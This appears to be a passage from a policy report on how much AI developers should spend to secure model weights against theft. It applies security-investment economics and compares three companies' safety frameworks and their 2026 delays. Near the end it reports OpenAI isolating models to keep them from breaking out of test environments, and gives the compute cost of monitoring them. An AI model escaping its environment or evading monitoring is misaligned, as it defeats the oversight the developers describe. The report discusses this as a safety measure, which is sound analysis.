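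If outsiders lose as much as the developer, the best budget for society is already above 37 percent of the developer's own expected loss. Under class I, a developer that considers only its own loss spends $0.5 billion and leaves a 10 percent yearly chance of theft. If a theft would also cost outsiders $90 billion, the best budget for society is $2.66 billion, which reduces the chance to 3.2 percent. The smaller budget leaves society $4.7 billion worse off.

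The 37 percent limit applies to total spending, so counting external losses can raise the budget by more than 37 percent of the expected external loss. Suppose the developer itself would lose $3.68 billion, the amount at which the first dollar of added security just breaks even under class II. Counting only that loss, it should spend nothing. If outsiders would lose another $1 billion, the best budget for society is $177 million, which is 88 percent of the $200 million expected external loss but 19 percent of the total expected loss.

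Companies seem to take little account of such losses. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives who make security decisions. The executives gave externalities little or no consideration and mostly described risk as expected loss. These interviews are more than ten years old and covered ordinary companies. An AI developer founded to reduce the dangers of AI may care more about people outside the company, but its shareholders still have no financial reason to pay to protect outsiders.

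A government could close the gap by sharing the cost. If L is the developer's own loss and E is the external loss, the government has to pay a fraction E/(L + E) of each added dollar of security spending. The developer then bears the same share of the cost as it receives of the benefit, so a self-interested developer chooses the best budget for society. With an external loss of $90 billion, the government's share is 90 percent, or about $2.4 billion of the $2.66 billion. Executives surveyed by Gordon and colleagues also valued cost sharing, grants and tax incentives most, though their companies would receive the money.

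Mandatory standards are the obvious alternative, but the executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed strongly resisted more regulation. Standards can even lower security if a company has a fixed security budget and already spends it in the best way, because a rule that makes it move money leaves it less secure. If the company can raise its budget, Gordon and colleagues find that regulation can improve security.

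### How economists budget for catastrophes

Economists who study catastrophic risks often start from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people would pay to lower their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones uses this method to ask how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

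He first draws a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In response, the United States reduced economic activity and gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP. He doubts that this was the right amount, but thinks it suggests that people will give up a great deal to lower a risk of this size. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

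In his model, people divide their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that they spend on lowering the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the remaining risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of remaining life divided by yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right side is 1.8 percent.

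The full calculation assumes a 1 percent risk and that spending can remove at most half of it. The removable half falls exponentially with spending, as in class II. Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. This drops to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing, either because the risk is very small or because spending does little to reduce it.

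These shares look too high for the inputs. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, prevents only about 41 cents of expected loss, so by this calculation the best budget in his main case is zero. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with ten years of spending but counts only one year of that spending.

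The broader conclusion can still hold despite this objection if spending is more effective than Jones assumes. In the published chapter, Jones maintains that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Over ten years, that costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers a 1 percent risk by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth. Whether it would is an open question. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that he cannot tell exactly what the right number is.

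Jones considers society's total spending on AI risk and does not estimate what protecting weights would achieve, but his method can give a rough idea of the stakes. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $3 billion security programme is worth its cost if it prevents 300 deaths on average. It would do that by taking about one in a million off the chance of a disaster that kills all 340 million Americans.

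No single company has a reason to make this calculation for the whole country. Jones calls the externalities of AI laboratories huge and says the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### What expected loss can still decide

A change of one in a million is far too small to measure, so an argument of this kind could justify almost any budget. This is the best reason to keep some form of expected-loss reasoning. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* points out, organisations have finite resources, and money spent on preventing a remote catastrophe can't be spent on preventing a more likely one.

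Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, defend cost–benefit analysis on similar grounds. Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, have argued for more spending to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object that one of the main longtermist arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot use it. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis avoids this result, and they argue that it still supports spending much more on catastrophic risk than governments do now.

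Some decisions don't require an estimate of the loss. If two programmes cost the same and protect against the same thieves, the one that lowers the chance of theft by more is better, whether a theft would cost $1 billion or $100 trillion. Comparing the chances of theft isn't enough when the programmes stop different thieves, because a criminal and a foreign government would do different amounts of harm.

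A developer or government deciding whether to buy a security programme can calculate how large the loss from a theft would have to be for the programme to pay for itself. For the $1.2 billion all-or-nothing programme in the worked calculation, a theft would have to cause more than $6.7 billion in losses, equivalent to 667 deaths at $10 million a life. Someone who believes that a stolen model could plausibly do that much harm on average can approve the programme without settling whether the worst case is $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

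A programme can also fail this test. If lowering the yearly chance of theft from 2 to 1 percent would cost $5 billion a year, a theft would have to do more than $500 billion of harm on average, equivalent to 50,000 deaths, for the programme to pass. A government that doubted a theft would do that much harm could spend the $5 billion on saving lives in another way.

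## How AI developers set their security, compared with the rule

Frontier developers appear to set their security through published safety frameworks rather than by comparing a budget with an expected loss. In its framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it tests for and the protection it will give a model that has them. The more harm a stolen model could do, the more capable the thieves its security should be able to stop.

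### What three companies have committed to

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels directly. Models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons call for "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A model that has substantially accelerated AI development calls for SL3. One that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost, calls for SL4.

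Level 2+ does not cover theft by states, and Google DeepMind's reasons for this limit resemble a cost–benefit test without numbers. It expects a model's weapons advice to help mainly people who lack the skill to steal the weights. It accepts that a state might want a model that is good at hacking, but judges that society could adapt to the theft, so stronger security would probably not justify the "costs to innovation".

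The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind may accept less if it protects its models at least as well as other developers protect similar ones, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It recommends SL4 only on the understanding that the whole field adopts it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

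In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is less firm and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic will keep at least its present protections, called ASL-3, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic (2026) still lists its 2024 plans for this level, which include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, giving researchers tools that never expose the weights, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 once models can replace the rare specialists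 needed to design new weapons, or can automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, arguing that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's restrictions than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. The standard that year also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop most insiders.

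Anthropic's promise to delay a model now depends on its competitors. If it alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. It can also pause in other circumstances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument.

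OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it must also reduce the risks during development if the model has "Critical" capability. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

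OpenAI does not name the attackers its controls should stop. It therefore doesn't explicitly exclude any, but outsiders can't tell which of RAND's security levels it is aiming for. It may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

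None of the three companies commits to SL5, RAND's highest level.

### The loss that a standard implies

The Gordon–Loeb model calculates the best security budget from the loss a breach would cause. A standard instead sets the highest acceptable chance that an attack succeeds, and the developer looks for the cheapest way to meet it. The developer then doesn't need to estimate the loss, λ, which was the input most worth measuring in the worked calculation. But whoever sets the standard has made a judgment about λ, even if it is unstated.

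That judgment can be recovered by running the model backwards. At the best budget, the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so −S_z × tλ = 1. A standard therefore implies

tλ = 1/(−S_z)

with S_z measured at the spending that just meets the standard.

The worked calculation uses v at 40 percent, t at 50 percent and the class II function v^(αz+1). If a standard requires that at most 1 percent of attempts succeed, meeting it costs ln(40)/(1.483 × 0.916), or about $2.7 billion. At that level of spending, −S_z is 0.0136 per billion dollars, so the spending is optimal if tλ is about $74 billion, which means λ is about $147 billion.

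By then, the developer is paying $7.36 million for each further cut of 0.01 percentage points in an attack's chance of success. Each cut lowers the yearly chance of theft by one in 20,000, so it is worth paying for only if a theft would cost at least 20,000 times the $7.36 million.

| Permitted success chance | Cost, class II | Implied λ, class II | Cost, class I | Implied λ, class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
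| 20% | $0.51bn | $7.4bn | $0.50bn | $10bn |
| 10% | $1.02bn | $15bn | $1.50bn | $40bn |
| 5% | $1.53bn | $29bn | $3.50bn | $160bn |
| 1% | $2.71bn | $147bn | $19.5bn | $4tn |

Halving the permitted chance of a breach doubles the implied loss under class II and quadruples it under class I. The same 1 percent standard could therefore imply a loss of $147 billion or $4 trillion, depending on a curve that nobody has measured.

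The baseline developer would lose $10 billion, so under class II the 1 percent standard makes sense only if outsiders would lose another $137 billion. At $10 million a life, that equals 13,700 deaths. Spending of $2.7 billion is 136 percent of the developer's own expected loss, but only 9 percent of the expected loss when those outside losses are included.

The calculation gives less information when protection can only be bought as a single package. The earlier programme costs $1.2 billion and cuts the chance of success from 40 to 4 percent, so a developer would have to buy it whether its standard allowed a 30 percent chance or only 5 percent. Either standard implies only that a theft would cost at least $6.7 billion.

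RAND's levels are also much looser than a 1 percent standard, since SL4 requires only that most standard state operations fail. In the invented example with several attackers, moving from SL3 to SL4 lowers the yearly chance of theft from 15.2 to 5.7 percent. Suppose the move cost $1 billion a year, which is also an invented figure. A company that declined it would be acting as if a theft cost less than about $10.5 billion. That could be a reasonable estimate of the company's own loss but far too low for society's.

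### Why the commitments depend on competitors

In the baseline, a developer that meets the 1 percent standard is about $1.3 billion a year worse off than it would be with the security budget that is best for itself. If it adopts the standard alone, a competitor that ignores the standard can spend that money on research.

One developer's security also benefits society less if its competitors are careless. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models, each has an independent 20 percent yearly chance of theft, and the first theft does all the harm. The chance of at least one theft is 59 percent. If one developer made its weights impossible to steal, the chance would fall to 49 percent, a reduction of 10 percentage points instead of the 20 it would achieve if it were the only developer.

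This is a sound reason for Google DeepMind to say that its recommended levels have limited social value unless the whole field applies them. It also weakens the commitments, because if every company may relax its security to match the others, the least careful one can end up setting the level for all. The argument is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic still promises to delay in that case.

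### What is public about spending and staff

None of the three frameworks gives a security budget, and neither does Anthropic's latest security roadmap or OpenAI's announcement of its new controls, so outsiders cannot check whether the 37 percent ceiling binds. Even a total budget would not be enough, because the ceiling limits only added spending.

Ladish (2024) recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was two people working part-time, including himself. By February 2024 it had a few dozen members and planned to double soon. The team grew rapidly, but these figures don't measure how much of its work protected weights.

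### Two delays in 2026

Delays are the clearest evidence of what developers will give up for security. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

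OpenAI then required its strictest controls for all work on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have Critical hacking ability. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still paused because they did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar amount. It did estimate that monitoring its models took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored, or $200 million for every $1 billion of inference.

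OpenAI's main purpose was to keep its own models from breaking out of their test environments, and the announcement does not mention outsiders stealing weights. Stronger network isolation should also make theft harder, so part of the cost would count towards z, but there is no way to tell how much.

Anthropic's delay concerned theft more directly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

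Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to make the weights harder to steal, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the six-week delay of the company's latest frontier model. He could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

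The delay may have cost more than the staff. At the $45 billion yearly profit used earlier for Anthropic's third quarter, six weeks of profit is about $5.2 billion. If the delay cost the company a tenth of that, it cost $520 million. A hundred employees at an assumed $1 million each cost $100 million a year. If half of the combined $620 million counts as protecting weights, that half is within the 37 percent ceiling as long as the expected loss from theft is at least $0.84 billion. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to replace these assumptions.

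### Do developers spend too little?

Ladish, who now runs the research group Palisade Research, guessed in 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, and that commercial incentives might get them to SL3 or, for some, SL4. He considered SL5 necessary because the leading AI companies would probably be high-priority targets for top states. He said reaching SL5 could take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget, though he called the budget figure a poorly calibrated guess.

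The Gordon–Loeb model supports his point about incentives. A third of a hypothetical $30 billion annual budget is $10 billion. If the yearly chance of theft is 20 percent, spending that much would stay within the 37 percent ceiling only if a theft cost the company at least $136 billion. Even if SL5 were an all-or-nothing purchase that removed the entire risk, a theft would have to cost at least $50 billion to justify the spending. The highest earlier estimate of a developer's own loss was $18 billion.

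The policy researcher Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, is more hopeful about protecting weights in particular. He agrees that current efforts will not stop sophisticated state attackers, and that the main drawback of security is slower work, not direct spending. A company with close competitors could not accept a measure that halved the speed of its research.

Brundage points out that weights are very large files and that almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Researchers and customers can use a model through an interface while hardware limits what leaves the data centre. Companies already protect the cryptographic keys behind secure websites in a similar way, although billions of people depend on those keys. Brundage also argues that companies and governments could share the cost of developing secure hardware and software.

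Cheaper security would help but would not remove the incentive problem. Suppose shared research doubled α in the class II baseline. Meeting the 1 percent standard would then cost $1.36 billion instead of $2.7 billion. Even then, a developer that counted only its own $10 billion loss would stop at a success chance of 7.4 percent and cut its budget from $736 million to $623 million. Brundage calls for government leadership and shared investment, so his disagreement with Ladish is mostly about how much strong protection has to cost.

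Anthropic's experience gives some support to each of them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says security depends on the weakest link and aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. If those improvements close separate routes to the weights, completing a strong majority may do little to stop a state. In the earlier example of nine routes, securing seven still leaves a state with a 60 percent chance of success. Anthropic also thinks its models could automate AI research as soon as early 2027, before that deadline, and it recommends SL4 for the industry once models can do this.

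In May 2026, Anthropic moved resources from a prototype of an extremely secure research environment to this general hardening, because it expected a greater safety benefit. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to test how much they would slow its work, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap does not include the size of the slowdown.
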